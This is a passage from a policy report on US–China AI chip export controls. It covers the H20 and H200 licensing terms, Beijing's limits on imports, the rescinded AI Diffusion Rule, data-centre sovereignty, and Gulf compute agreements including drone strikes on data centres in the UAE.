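China responded on 4 October by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which package about 70 per cent of the chips the company makes in Europe. Within weeks Honda cut production in North America and Volkswagen warned of stoppages. After the Busan meeting the White House announced that China would let shipments resume, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order.

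Nexperia's chips gave China leverage over car makers, even though other companies can make them and they are not used to train AI models. The chips were so cheap that car makers had not thought it worth having a second supplier. Few had kept large stocks, and approving a new supplier takes months.

### What the pressure has bought

One change in American chip policy was explicitly part of a bargain. In Busan, the United States suspended BIS's affiliate rule for a year and China suspended its October controls, which the White House describes as an exchange. The rule would have extended the Entity List to thousands of companies, including affiliates of Chinese chip makers, so suspending it was a real concession, but the performance limits on AI chips stayed in place.

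An earlier case is nearly as clear. In May 2025 the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China. After talks in London, the Chinese Commerce Ministry said it would approve eligible export applications for controlled goods and that Washington would cancel a series of restrictions in return. Washington lifted the software restrictions within days, but they were only about six weeks old, and the administration may have imposed them partly to have something to trade.

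The evidence on whether the United States traded H20 sales for rare earths is contradictory. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in June 2025 that chips were not being exchanged for rare earths. In July, when the administration let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that this was part of the agreement on rare-earth magnets. Sacks said the decision was meant to take customers from Huawei. Lutnick was in a position to know, but he may also have wanted to present a reversal as a trade.

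No published document connects the approval of H200 sales in December 2025 with minerals, so any link is an inference. The timing fits, since the approval came five weeks after the Busan meeting, and a US government worried about magnet supplies might well have wanted to avoid a new dispute with China. But McGuire attributes the decision partly to fears that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor, and Nvidia had lobbied for such sales all year.

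Chinese pressure may also have prevented new controls. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the Commerce Department had been told to hold back new technology restrictions to protect the trade talks. China's ability to withhold minerals may have mattered most here, though unpublished rules are hard to count.

The remote access rule of November 2026 is evidence that China's leverage has limits. BIS announced the rule a week after China had extended the rare-earth pause. Beijing had threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead with the restrictions, according to a note by UBS analyst Nana Antiedu quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026), but eight days after the announcement it extended the suspension of the metals ban. So far, Chinese leverage has undone recent American measures and perhaps delayed others, but the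 controls on HBM and the ban on extreme ultraviolet machines, which do the most to hold Huawei back, have stayed in place through every round of talks.

China's leverage should weaken as other countries build refineries, but that takes years and billions of dollars. Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would "catch them" within ten months. Freedom Bunker calls this too optimistic and expects China to dominate the supply chain until at least 2030. Epoch expects Huawei to remain behind Nvidia for just as long. In the meantime, China can do damage faster, because a car factory without magnets stops within weeks, while a data centre that can't buy new chips can keep using its old ones for years.

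## What happened when the United States licensed chips for China

The United States let Nvidia sell China two chips it had previously barred, the H20 in July 2025 and the much stronger H200 that December. These decisions come close to testing whether selling chips creates dependence. If Huang is right that it does, Chinese companies should have gone back to Nvidia as soon as they could and bought less from Huawei. They did try to buy very large numbers of Nvidia's chips, but the Chinese government let in only a small part of what they wanted.

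### The H20

Nvidia built the H20 to fit under the October 2023 limits, and it has a TPP of 2,368, or 0.15 H100-equivalents. But its memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100, so it runs trained models far better than one would expect from its TPP. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, because the chips might end up in a supercomputer there. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

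The ban lasted about three months. In July the administration promised licences, and in August Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the chips they sold in China. He had first asked for 20 per cent. Lawyers doubted this was legal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for processing licence applications.

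The Chinese government then discouraged the purchases. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July to ask whether the H20 contained back doors, which Nvidia denied. Nvidia had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s (roughly 105,000 H100-equivalents) when Beijing told companies to stop buying them, citing security, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. Nvidia stopped production, and finished dies lay unused at Amkor, an American packaging company. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025. In the quarter to October, although it now had licences, it sold about $50 million. The US government's 15 per cent share of that would have been about $7.5 million.

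### The terms for the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds, according to a law firm's account on JD Supra. The H200 has more than six times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

The government collects the 25 per cent as an import duty. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* explains that TSMC makes the chips and Nvidia ships them to the United States for inspection before they go on to China. This route seems designed to avoid the ban on export taxes, because the government charges the duty when the chips enter the country. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) says the new tariff came in alongside the export rule and used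 the same performance thresholds. Nvidia planned to charge about $27,000 for an H200, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, a Russian summary of Reuters reporting. The duty on that price would be $6,750.

The rule took effect on 15 January 2026. It set limits of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second for memory bandwidth. The MI325X only just fits under them, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, exceeds both. Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", an argument close to Huang's.

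BIS also capped the volume. The total TPP of a given chip that a company exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States, for use there, since the chip went on sale. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers by the time it applied, it could send 500,000 to China. Nvidia could not use this route for another chip designed only for China, because a chip with no American sales would have an allowance of zero. The allowance also stops growing once American customers move on to newer models. But it does not depend on how much compute China already has, and each product gets its own allowance.

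Before export, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States has to test the chips on American soil. The laboratory must have no financial interest in the deal beyond its fee, and it can test a sample from each batch. The test guards against mislabelling by confirming that the chips are no faster than the application claims, but it does not show who will use them.

The exporter must also certify for itself that the sales will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American users. ServerNews reports that Nvidia had already asked TSMC to make more H200s when advanced capacity was short everywhere, which is hard to reconcile with those conditions. Nvidia replied that licensed sales to China would not affect its ability to supply customers in the United States.

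Military users may not use the chips, even remotely. A buyer that rents out computing power may not transfer a model trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. BIS would find the rule on transferring models very hard to enforce inside China, because models are easy to copy.

Congress later asked how officials had set the conditions for individual licences. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Kessler sent Teter proposed conditions around early 2026. Teter shared them with Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese companies, collected their edits and presented their position on a call with American officials. This account is the Republican majority's summary of a private interview. Regulators need to know whether buyers can meet their conditions,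 but these buyers had an interest in weak ones. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said that Teter knew of no checks on H200s after they were shipped to China, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026). If there were none, compliance depended heavily on the buyers' word.

### The licences BIS granted

Export licence applications are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish the applications for AI chips going to Chinese companies. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that 3.4 million chips were requested and more than 879,000 approved, and that Nvidia asked to sell through companies that may be smuggling fronts.

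Companies filed 54 applications from December 2025 to May 2026, a rate close to the extra 100 a year that BIS had predicted in its rule. According to a Russian trade report, *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026), BIS approved 21 applications for 879,868 chips, denied one, returned nine without a decision and was still reviewing 23.

The number of H100-equivalents depends on how many of the chips came from AMD, since an H200 counts as one and an MI325X as 1.32. According to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, AMD had permission to send about 75,000 chips each to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent, and another 75,000 to the ride-hailing company Didi. Where the supplier is unclear, the table gives a range from the total if all the chips were H200s to the total if all were MI325Xs.

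| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of total | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 17.0% | 174,000 |
| ByteDance | 150,000 | 17.0% | 174,000 |
| Didi | 99,780 | 11.3% | 124,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% | 43,000 to 57,000 |
| Li Auto | 8,260 | 0.9% | 8,300 to 10,900 |
| Great Wall Motor | 4,800 | 0.5% | 4,800 to 6,300 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% | 4,000 to 5,300 |
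| Other buyers | 345,028 | 39.2% | 345,000 to 456,000 |
| Total | 879,868 | 100% | 950,000 to 1.08 million |

BIS had approved more computing power in six months than Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. The approved chips would have increased China's total computing power, which ChinaTalk estimates at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, by about a third.

BIS approved more chips for Didi than for Alibaba, which runs one of China's largest cloud businesses, but only because it had not approved Alibaba's main request, for 610,000 chips. BIS also returned all five applications to supply data centres that ByteDance, TikTok and Alibaba Cloud use in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Those applications covered more than 1.1 million chips, nearly half of them for a ByteDance unit in Malaysia. BIS's refusal to proceed was predictable because the January rule had kept the presumption of denial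 for Chinese companies outside China.

Excluding these applications, about 2.3 million chips remain. To ship them all under the cap, Nvidia and AMD would have had to sell 4.6 million H200s and MI325Xs in America. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia had sold about 4 million chips of the H200's generation, including H100s. The applicants therefore asked for more chips than the rule could allow. The requests may also overstate demand, since a buyer unsure of getting a licence has good reason to apply through both suppliers.

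Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese armed forces. Alibaba and Tencent deny being military companies. The list does not prohibit exports to them, and BIS applies a separate legal test for military users. Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* reports that the Commerce Department defended its approvals by pointing to the rule's "significant additional national security-related requirements".

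### From approval to delivery

Neither Nvidia nor AMD had shipped any chips under the approved licences by 11 May 2026, the committee's documents show. Nvidia had told customers in December 2025 that it hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from stock by mid-February, according to tportal's *Nvidia do sredine veljače namjerava započeti s isporukama H200 čipova Kini*, a Croatian summary of Reuters reporting.

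Deliveries had started by the summer, but they were small. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that his remarks also covered Hong Kong.

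Four months later, in November, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Another source said that several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in the previous few months. If Kessler's account and this one are both right, nearly all of the 600,000 arrived after mid-July.

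The size of the stockpile is plausible. BIS had approved at most about 655,000 H200s by May, not counting the AMD chips that Mathur lists, and it may have approved more since. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so for BIS, a licensed chip in a Hong Kong warehouse has already reached China. But the stockpile figure comes from anonymous sources, and Nvidia did not comment on it.

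When the committee published its data, Nvidia said that "despite receiving some licences, we have since stopped shipping H200s to China", according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. The statement is consistent with Nvidia having hundreds of thousands of chips stuck at the border, though it did not include a reason for stopping.

### How Beijing limited the purchases

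China's government has restricted purchases of Nvidia chips through meetings, informal instructions and customs checks, without ever publishing a general ban. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from press reports. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the internet regulator had told companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had made for China. In October the newspaper reported that customs officers were carrying out strict checks at major ports to enforce the guidance. They later widened the search to all advanced chips that American law forbade, so for a time they and BIS were both looking for the same smuggled chips.

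The H200 was harder for Beijing to turn down, because Chinese companies could not buy anything as good at home. By the end of December 2025 they had ordered more than 2 million, about three times Nvidia's stock, according to ServerNews. Officials from two ministries met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many they needed and what for. Tom's Hardware reports that the officials considered letting companies import H200s only if they also bought Chinese processors from Huawei or Cambricon.

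In January 2026, as the American rule took effect, Chinese customs told clearing agents that H200s could not enter the country. Reuters reported the ban but could not establish whether it was permanent. By July, according to a report in The Information cited by CNA, companies could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but officials wanted them to run the finished models on Chinese processors. This reserves the foreign chips for training, the work that is hardest to move to Huawei's chips.

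James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, describes the approval of the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. Beijing required each company to keep outside the mainland most of the chips that the United States had licensed for it. This requirement would explain the Hong Kong stockpile better than slow paperwork does.

Chinese demand for AI chips continued. By the end of October 2026, according to CNA, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to export, at a list price of over $35 billion. If each card has a TPP below 4,800, the order is equivalent to at most 910,000 H100s.

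### Did the offers create dependence?

After three years of controls, China's largest technology companies still badly wanted Nvidia's chips. Lock-in to CUDA probably explains some of this demand, but Huawei could not make enough chips, and a company short of compute will buy whatever it can get. The companies' orders are therefore weaker evidence of lock-in than they seem. Stronger evidence would be a customer turning down a Huawei chip of similar quality that was immediately available, and few Chinese companies have had that choice.

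Even strong Chinese demand for chips gives Washington little leverage if Beijing controls imports. Fewer than 200,000 H200s would be about 7 per cent of China's compute, by ChinaTalk's estimate. Cutting off a supply that small would hurt a few training projects for a while. Supporters of sales had expected Chinese companies to become dependent on American chips, and paid too little attention to the Chinese government's willingness to overrule those companies.

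The episode also weakens the argument that American controls are to blame for China's push for self-reliance. Nvidia said in December 2025 that blocking all exports had only helped its foreign competitors. If the controls alone had driven that push, an offer of nearly 900,000 good chips should have weakened it, but Beijing kept most of them out. It did so to protect the market for Huawei's later chips rather than Huawei's sales that year, which were already limited by shortages of memory and processors. Keeping 600,000 H200s idle meant giving up compute equal to about two-thirds of what Huawei was expected to produce in 2026.

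Supporters of sales reply, fairly, that Beijing was reacting to Washington's earlier actions, including its reversals over the H20. The terms were also poor. China could buy only half as many of an ageing chip as American customers had bought, with a 25 per cent duty, and its companies had to give the US government a list of remote users. A fair test of Huang's theory would need years of reliable sales, which no American administration is likely to offer now. Lifting some of the controls in 2025 was not enough to change China's course, but that doesn't establish what China would have done if the controls had never existed.

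Beijing could also limit imports without cutting Chinese companies off from Nvidia hardware, because they already rented a great deal of compute abroad. And the decision is easy to reverse. If the Hong Kong stockpile is as large as Reuters was told, letting those chips across the border would increase China's compute by about a fifth.

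## What a data centre's location gives its host and its supplier

Once an American chip is in China, the Chinese government decides who may use it, and the US government can do little except block further exports. Elsewhere, control is usually divided between host and supplier. A data centre in Abu Dhabi or Johor is subject to local law, but it usually runs on American chips and may be operated by an American company.

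People who ask whether a country controls its own compute tend to mix up several questions. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates three: how much compute is on the country's territory, which countries the data centres' owners come from, and which countries the chipmakers come from. The study looked at nine cloud providers with about 70 per cent of the world market and found that the answer for a given country depends on which question one asks. A local company may also own a data centre that an American company runs. In a dispute the operator usually matters more than the owner, because its staff have the passwords.

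### What each kind of control can do

| Source of control | Who holds it | What the holder can do in a dispute | How soon it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law of the land | Host government | Inspect, cut the power, order a shutdown, seize the equipment | Hours or days |
| The operator's nationality | Operator and its home government | Suspend customers, withdraw models, hand over or withhold data | Minutes or days |
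| The supply of chips, spares and software | Supplier and its home government | Refuse new chips, repairs and updates | Months or years |

The host has the most control over the building. Its police can enter, and its courts can forbid the owner to take anything out. Even governments with a good reputation for protecting property intervene in companies, as the Dutch government did when it took control of decisions at Nexperia. But a host that seizes a data centre may not get usable models or customer data, because the operator can delete the encryption keys from abroad and make both unreadable. The chips would still work, and competent engineers could load an open-weight model onto them, but nobody would replace the chips when they failed, and other foreign investors would become more wary.

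An operator can cut off a customer remotely. In July 2025 Microsoft blocked email and data access for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, a few days after the European Union sanctioned Nayara. India had imposed no such sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service after about a week. The case involved office software, not AI chips, but a cloud company can suspend access to chips in the same way. The case also suggests that local courts can constrain an operator that wants to keep its business in the country.

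The operator's home government can use this hold as well. International law lets a state regulate its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. The United States and China have both passed laws that make their companies hand over data on request wherever the data are stored. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how far this reaches. They collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, with a combined value of about $360 billion:

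| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of value, AI projects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | about 0% |
| Domestic (not American or Chinese) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run few of the projects but most of the expensive AI ones. These numbers are rough because they use money as a proxy for compute and miss many Chinese projects, which China publishes little about. The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf projects. Richardson and colleagues also point out that a government with a legal claim over an operator may not control it, because control depends on whether the company cooperates and whether the government can enforce its orders.

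Most countries lack even the first kind of control. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, Oxford researchers counted 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres) and found AI chips in 132 of them, in only 33 countries. Only 24 of those countries had infrastructure for training models. This count excludes government supercomputers and companies' private clusters, but few countries without an AI cloud region have large ones.

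Judging by failure rates, a host without spare chips would lose capacity only gradually if its supplier stopped delivering. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 148 interruptions from faulty processors and 72 from faulty memory in 54 days. If each fault had required a new chip, Meta would have had to replace about 9 per cent of the cluster's chips in a year. The true rate is probably lower, because engineers can often restart a faulty chip.

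American law can speed this up. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed abroad can need a new US authorisation under the November 2026 rule if the data centre starts using them for large Chinese customers. Washington can penalise the operator and refuse it further supplies, though it still can't switch the chips off.

The American companies Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI now sell "sovereignty" packages in response to these concerns among foreign governments. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that the packages increase domestic control over computing infrastructure, data and the local use of models, but often shift a customer's dependence rather than remove it. For example, a ministry that keeps its data on a locally staffed Microsoft cloud is less exposed to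 foreign court orders but would be just as vulnerable to a ban on Nvidia's exports. CSET's *Securing the Future of Trusted Semiconductor Supply Chains* argues that a mixture of domestic and foreign control is emerging worldwide. If so, the practical choice for a host is which of the three kinds of control to pay for.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to settle by regulation where the world's compute would stand. BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Trump took office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. It required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, and then exempted or favoured buyers according to three tiers of countries:

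- **Close allies:** 18 of them, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy almost without restriction.
- **Restricted countries:** China, Russia and the rest remained almost entirely shut out.
- **Everyone else:** about 120 countries faced caps. They included Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and also some members of NATO and the European Union.

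As in the 2023 rule, a company's headquarters counted as well as its location.

For the middle tier, BIS set a limit of 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027. Dividing by the H100's TPP gives the number of chips:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

The same allowance would have bought about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s. According to Mayer Brown (2025), BIS would have presumptively approved applications up to the cap and refused anything above it. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that chips below the performance threshold, such as the H20, did not count towards the cap.

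The cap looks severe beside the hundreds of thousands of chips that the largest American companies were buying, and The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) complained that it held whole countries to a fraction of one such company's computing power. But there were several ways to go over it:

| Route for a middle-tier country | Limit in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 1,700 |
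| Ordinary licences, whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 49,900 |
| The same, if its government signed a security agreement with Washington | 99,800 |
| A local company that BIS had approved, over two years | 320,000 |

Small orders and purchases by approved companies did not count towards the national cap, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). Thirty universities and companies, each buying its full allowance of small orders, would have imported more chips in one year than the national cap allowed in three. One approved local company could have obtained six times the cap. The cap therefore mattered mainly for large buyers who would not or could not meet the security conditions for approval.

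American cloud companies faced different limits. An approved company headquartered in the United States had to keep at least half of its AI compute there. It could put no more than a quarter outside the allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. A company with a million H100-equivalents could have placed 70,000 in the UAE, more than the country could buy under the ordinary cap. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that this let American technology companies keep building in most of the world without applying for individual licences. Gibson Dunn could find no precedent in American export regulations for rules on where a company keeps its computers.

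BIS distinguished between a data centre's location and its operator. It was willing to allow large amounts of compute in countries it only partly trusted if an American company ran it, and much less willing if a local company did. It also wanted the best models to still be trained in the United States and allied countries. BIS wrote in the rule that buyers in the middle tier would be able to develop models "short of the frontier", and Gibson Dunn explains that BIS set the limits for approved local companies about a year, or one generation of models, behind the size of cluster it expected leading developers to need.

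### Why the rule never took effect

Industry objected to the rule at once. Jason Oxman, head of the Information Technology Industry Council, said it could fragment supply chains and discourage the use of American technology, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. Ned Finkle of Nvidia called it an "anti-China" measure in name only that would do nothing for American security. Ken Glueck of Oracle pointed out that it put Israel and Yemen in the same tier. Finance News Network's *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs* reports that in April seven Republican senators asked the Commerce Secretary to scrap the rule because customers would turn to cheap Chinese substitutes.

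The senators' argument was weak in the short run, since Huawei had few chips to spare for Switzerland or India. The diplomatic objection was stronger, because governments that considered themselves American allies had learned from a published list that Washington did not fully regard them as such. They also had no reason to think the caps would rise as AI models grew.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its officers not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule would have burdened companies, stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Trump arrived in Riyadh the same day to begin a tour of the Gulf. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were both in the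 middle tier, so the rule's caps would have hindered the agreements he was about to announce.

Officials had told reporters that they might replace the tiers with agreements between governments. Finance News Network noted that this would let Washington use access to chips as leverage in wider negotiations. A published cap gives Washington little to bargain with, because every country in a tier knows how many chips it is entitled to. A host with its own agreement can get far more chips than any rule would have allowed, but it needs Washington's continued goodwill to keep getting them.

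The administration considered a general rule again in early 2026. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes a draft that sorted buyers by volume instead of by country, counting orders in Nvidia GB300s. (The GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, or 3.8 H100-equivalents, because of its fast 4-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit numbers it is closer to 2.3.) Orders of up to 1,000 GB300s, or about 3,800 H100-equivalents, would have had quick approval. Larger buyers would have had to disclose how they used the chips and admit American inspectors. Buyers seeking 200,000 or more in one country, about 760,000 H100-equivalents, would have needed an agreement between governments and had to invest in American AI infrastructure.

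The Commerce Department denied that it was bringing back the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", but then withdrew its draft AI hardware export rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. An official told Reuters that the draft had never got beyond an early stage. Location has continued to matter. Even before the November 2026 rule, shipments to about 40 countries needed a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

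### The Gulf agreements and Pax Silica

Trump and the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, announced a planned 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. That is about five times the power of the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026. G42 is building the campus, and American companies are to run most of it. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI and Oracle, which planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies.

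If the chips are B200s or GB300s, the yearly total is equivalent to 1.1 to 1.9 million H100s. One small country would then receive more compute each year than Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, though the reported figure is a maximum rather than an order.

The US government has licensed a smaller amount. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s in the UAE and had received licences for 60,400 more, a total of about 26,000 H100-equivalents. Later that month the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 and the same number for Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company. Each authorisation is equivalent to about 133,000 H100s, more than two and a half times what the Diffusion Rule's ordinary cap would have allowed either country over three years.

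The hosts paid partly by investing in the United States. Tom's Hardware reported that licences for Nvidia and Cerebras, an American maker of very large AI chips, required buyers to put a dollar into American AI infrastructure for every dollar they spent on their own. The UAE had already promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home. It also agreed to align its rules against chip diversion with American ones. Hosts can have extensive security duties.

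| | US–UAE | US–Saudi Arabia | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2025 | May and November 2025 | December 2025 |
| Chips promised | Up to 500,000 a year, as reported (1.1 to 1.9 million H100-equivalents) | Up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, in Humain's plans, some of them for sites in the US (1.4 to 2.3 million) | None |
| Power promised | 5 gigawatts | 500 megawatts for Elon Musk's xAI, among other projects | None |
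| Licensed or delivered | Microsoft: about 6,800 H100-equivalents in place and 19,000 licensed by November 2025. G42: up to 133,000 licensed | Humain: up to 133,000 H100-equivalents licensed | Not applicable |
| Share for US operators | About 80 per cent, as reported | No published share | Not applicable |
| What the US gives | Licences and, since July 2026, easier export terms | Licences | Political backing and joint projects |
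| What partners give | Matching investment, rules against diversion | Matching investment, a pledge of nearly $1 trillion across all industries | Cooperation on minerals, energy, chips and data centres |
| Public text | Summaries of the agreement; the July 2026 rule in full | Summaries | The declaration |
| Binding text | The July 2026 rule and individual licences | Individual licences | None |

Neither Washington nor its Gulf partners publish a running count of deliveries, so outsiders can't tell how much of the licensed total has arrived. Licences bind the companies that hold them but are normally confidential. Governments can't enforce a memorandum between them in court.

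The most solid public text is the export rule that BIS published in the Federal Register on 14 July 2026. It moves the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose members qualify for the most generous licence exceptions. BIS justified this by the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its promise to implement its own export controls, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that the rule widens access to exceptions. The rule also names the particular parties in the UAE that may receive certain advanced chips without a licence, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) likewise describes approval as specific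 to each entity. Some press reports therefore wrongly concluded that the whole country could now buy advanced chips without a licence.

A list of approved companies gives Washington finer control than a national quota does. BIS can remove one company without insulting the country, and each company on the list has its own reason to comply. The UAE can't rely on the rule as it could on a treaty, because BIS can amend it on its own. Four months later, BIS wrote a new licence requirement for the UAE, though it kept an exception for approved entities.

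Pax Silica is a much looser arrangement. Helberg launched it at the State Department to bring friendly countries together along the whole supply chain, from minerals to data centres. By the end of February 2026, the signatories of its declaration included Australia, Britain, Greece, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose companies TSMC and ASML hold the tightest chokepoints in the chain, attended the launch but were not among the early signatories. Members get no quota of chips, and Singapore's membership did not exempt it from the November 2026 rule. Membership may help a government get a hearing in Washington. Singapore got one, but its other ties to the United States make it hard to tell whether membership helped.

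### Power and money against exposure

American companies build in the Gulf mainly because they can get electricity there sooner. Connecting a very large data centre to an American grid can take several years, and local opposition adds to the delay. In Abu Dhabi the state controls land, energy and much of the capital, and the national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairs both G42 and MGX, so a developer needs few separate approvals. Gulf capital also attracts American companies. Huang has put the cost of a gigawatt of AI data centres at $50 billion or more, most of it for chips and the equipment around them, and few private investors can pay that in advance. OpenAI says the Abu Dhabi site could serve users within 2,000 miles, up to half of the world's population.

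But a data centre is also a large, fixed target full of equipment that is hard to replace. On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. Customers, including banks and payment companies, lost services, and Amazon advised those with systems in the region to move them elsewhere. In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi by name.

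These were ordinary cloud data centres, and the attacks did not destroy a large AI cluster. Cloud companies divide each region into several zones, with separate buildings and power supplies, so that a fire or a failed substation stops only one. The drones defeated this precaution by hitting two of the three zones in the UAE on the same day. Copies in another country would have survived, but some customers are legally required to keep their data in their own country. A host country that insists on local storage to protect its sovereignty therefore makes these customers more exposed to war.

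Some kinds of AI work withstand an attack better than others. A company training a model saves its progress at least every few hours and can keep copies abroad, so it would lose little work, but it would need another cluster of the same size to continue. A company serving a finished model can move users to other sites if it has spare chips there. In both cases the chips are the hardest thing to replace, because demand exceeds what TSMC can make. Half a million chips a year would be about a twelfth of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026.

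The Diffusion Rule limited how much compute a company could lose in one country, a merit its critics rarely mentioned. A company that kept no more than 7 per cent of its compute in any one middle-tier country could not lose more than that to a war or seizure there. What the governments have published about the Gulf agreements includes no comparable limit. Reserving most of the chips for American operators protects Washington against misuse by the host, but not against drone attacks on the data centres.

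Supporters of building in the Gulf could answer that American sites have their own weaknesses, and that a year's delay in getting power may cost a developer more than a small chance of losing a building. That is a reasonable risk for a company with sites on several continents. It is a worse one for the American government, which may have to defend the buildings. The UAE may see American protection as one of the benefits of hosting them.

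### The licence letter of June 2026

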